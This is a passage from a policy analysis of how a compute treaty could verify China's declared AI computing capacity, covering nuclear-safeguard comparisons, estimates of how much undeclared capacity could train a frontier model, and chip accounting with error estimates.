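The building is harder to move than the chips. At 1.25 kilowatts a chip, those 10,000 chips need about 12.5 megawatts, so the new site would need a large electricity supply and a lot of cooling. Baker and colleagues suggest satellite images as an additional check. But a company can rent its chips to the army without moving them, and neither tracking the chips nor satellite images would reveal that.

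Nuclear material is a closer comparison to computing hardware than a chemical plant is, because a state can move it or change its purpose. China's record with nuclear material is discouraging, because China lets inspectors safeguard it only at facilities it has offered and no longer reports its stock of civil plutonium.

The army's access to civil clusters could make China more or less willing to declare them. If a declaration covers only machines, the army can use a declared commercial centre without the declaration showing it, so China has less reason to hide the centre. But rivals might count every civil chip as a possible military one, as some analysts do with civil plutonium, which gives China a reason to keep the declared total low. If the declaration must also cover what jobs the chips run, China has a further reason to withhold any commercial centre that the army uses.

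A compute declaration could also help a rival harm the state that files it. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States and is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in foreign data centres. If China listed the foreign data centres its companies rent, American officials would see where to tighten the rule next.

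The type of chip may be the most sensitive entry in a declaration of compute inside China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind", The Straits Times reported. If China declared how many of each chip it had, the United States could check that opinion and adjust its export controls. Chip types may become less sensitive as Chinese chips improve. The speeds of China's supercomputers may have become less sensitive in the same way by the time it submitted LineShine to the world ranking.

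A compute treaty, unlike one covering chemical factories, would have to settle whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia belong on China's list, Malaysia's or both. If each state declared the chips on its own territory, Malaysia could report these regardless of what China did. Inspectors could also compare Malaysia's declaration with China's, much as they can compare a trading partner's records with a state's declared nuclear exports.

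One reply to these doubts is that China already collects most of the data a civil declaration would need, so it could not plausibly claim not to know where its biggest civil clusters were. Its published totals would also make a very low declaration easy to notice. If China had declared 1.5 million PFLOPS for the end of September 2026, other governments could have pointed to the 2.592 million that state television reported.

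This reply shows that China can declare its civil compute, but China also knew how much civil plutonium it had and stopped reporting it anyway. The published totals are an imperfect check because they may be too high.

### What a withheld share could do

A small omission could matter if the missing machines were enough to train a powerful model. The number of operations they could perform in one training run is:

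operations = national capacity × share withheld × utilisation × seconds

China had 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity at the end of March 2026, according to CGTN, which is 1.88 × 10^21 operations a second. Suppose China left 1 per cent of this out of its declaration and ran those chips at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days:

1.88 × 10^21 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6 × 10^25

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train its Grok 4 model. This was Epoch's largest published estimate as of September 2025, and developers have probably used more since. China would have had to leave about 8.5 per cent of its March capacity, or 160,000 PFLOPS, undeclared to perform as many operations in 90 days. By the end of September its total capacity was larger, and about 6.2 per cent would have been enough.

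The share of capacity needed would halve if the run lasted 180 days, and would double if utilisation were 20 per cent instead of 40.

Rated capacity is also spread over many sites, so the missing 8.5 per cent might not be usable together. If it were in small centres in a hundred towns, with different chips and slow connections, most of it would be useless for a single large training run. CGTN reports that more than 80 per cent of rated capacity is in eight national hubs. This may make it easier to link sites, but the hubs are regions rather than single buildings.

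Suppose instead that China kept the 160,000 PFLOPS in one place, on chips rated at 1 PFLOPS each. At 1.25 kilowatts a chip, the site would draw about 200 megawatts, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a good chance of noticing it. Thirty-two sites with 5,000 chips each would draw about 6 megawatts apiece and be much less conspicuous, but China would have to link them well enough to work on one model. The 1 per cent case is easier to hide because it needs only about 19,000 chips and 24 megawatts.

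The army could also use a much smaller hidden cluster to run models that civil companies had trained. Global Times (2026) cites a Chinese industry forecast that running models will take up 80 per cent of the country's computing market by 2029.

Capacity grows so quickly that an honest declaration could omit more of it than any of these hidden clusters would contain. If China had filed its June figure in October 2026, it would have left out about 16 per cent of its capacity. Inspectors could not tell a deliberate omission from ordinary growth unless the treaty fixed a date for the count.

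### Counting chips to find what is missing

Inspectors can't find an undeclared cluster by visiting the declared ones, but they may be able to work out that chips are missing. If they knew how many chips had entered the country's stock and how many had left it, they could subtract the number declared:

undeclared chips = chips made in China + chips imported − chips exported or scrapped − chips declared

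Imports here include smuggled chips. Scher and Thiergart think this approach is promising because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor. Inspectors could count new chips at the factories that make them, then check that each one reached a declared site.

Without that access, outsiders have no reliable count of how many AI chips Chinese factories make. They can make a rough estimate from the official capacity figures, but only by assuming how powerful each chip is. China added 712,000 PFLOPS between the end of March and the end of September 2026, which is 712,000 chips at 1 PFLOPS each or about 2.4 million at 0.3 PFLOPS each. An analyst who knew the capacity exactly but not the type of chip could be wrong about the number by a factor of three, and would still not know how many were Chinese-made.

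Imports are uncertain too. According to The Straits Times, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third. The November restrictions may reduce both. The smuggled share would be close to the 8.5 per cent in the Grok 4 example. A count of chips in China would not include the chips abroad.

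An example with invented figures shows how these errors combine. Suppose analysts estimate that China has 2.6 million AI chips. Their estimates might be accurate to within 25 per cent for domestic production, 10 per cent for legal imports and 50 per cent for smuggling. The last column covers a case in which inspectors gain access to Chinese factories and reduce the error in domestic production to 2 per cent.

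| Source of chips | Estimate | Error without factory access | Error with factory access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 1,600,000 | ±400,000 | ±32,000 |
| Imported legally | 700,000 | ±70,000 | ±70,000 |
| Smuggled | 300,000 | ±150,000 | ±150,000 |
| Total | 2,600,000 | ±433,000 | ±169,000 |

If the errors are independent, the error in the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. Without factory access, that error is about 433,000 chips, so a hidden cluster of 160,000 would be well within the error. Factory access would cut the error to about 169,000, but the cluster would still be too small to detect. Almost all of the remaining error would come from smuggling, which factory inspectors in China could not see. American investigators may know more about smuggled chips than anyone else outside China, but they would have to share that information for it to reduce the error.

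Rapid growth makes declarations go out of date, but it would also make chip accounting easier over time. Inspectors would be least certain about the chips China already had when a treaty began. If China's capacity kept growing at 146 per cent a year, as it did in the year to September 2026, those chips would make up about 41 per cent of the total after one year and 17 per cent after two. Inspectors at the factories could have counted most of the rest.

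A shortfall in declared chips would not show who had the missing ones. The army might have them, a company might be hiding smuggled hardware, or a supplier might have unsold stock in a warehouse. Chip accounting could show that a declaration was incomplete, but inspectors would have to find the chips to learn whether China had withheld something military.
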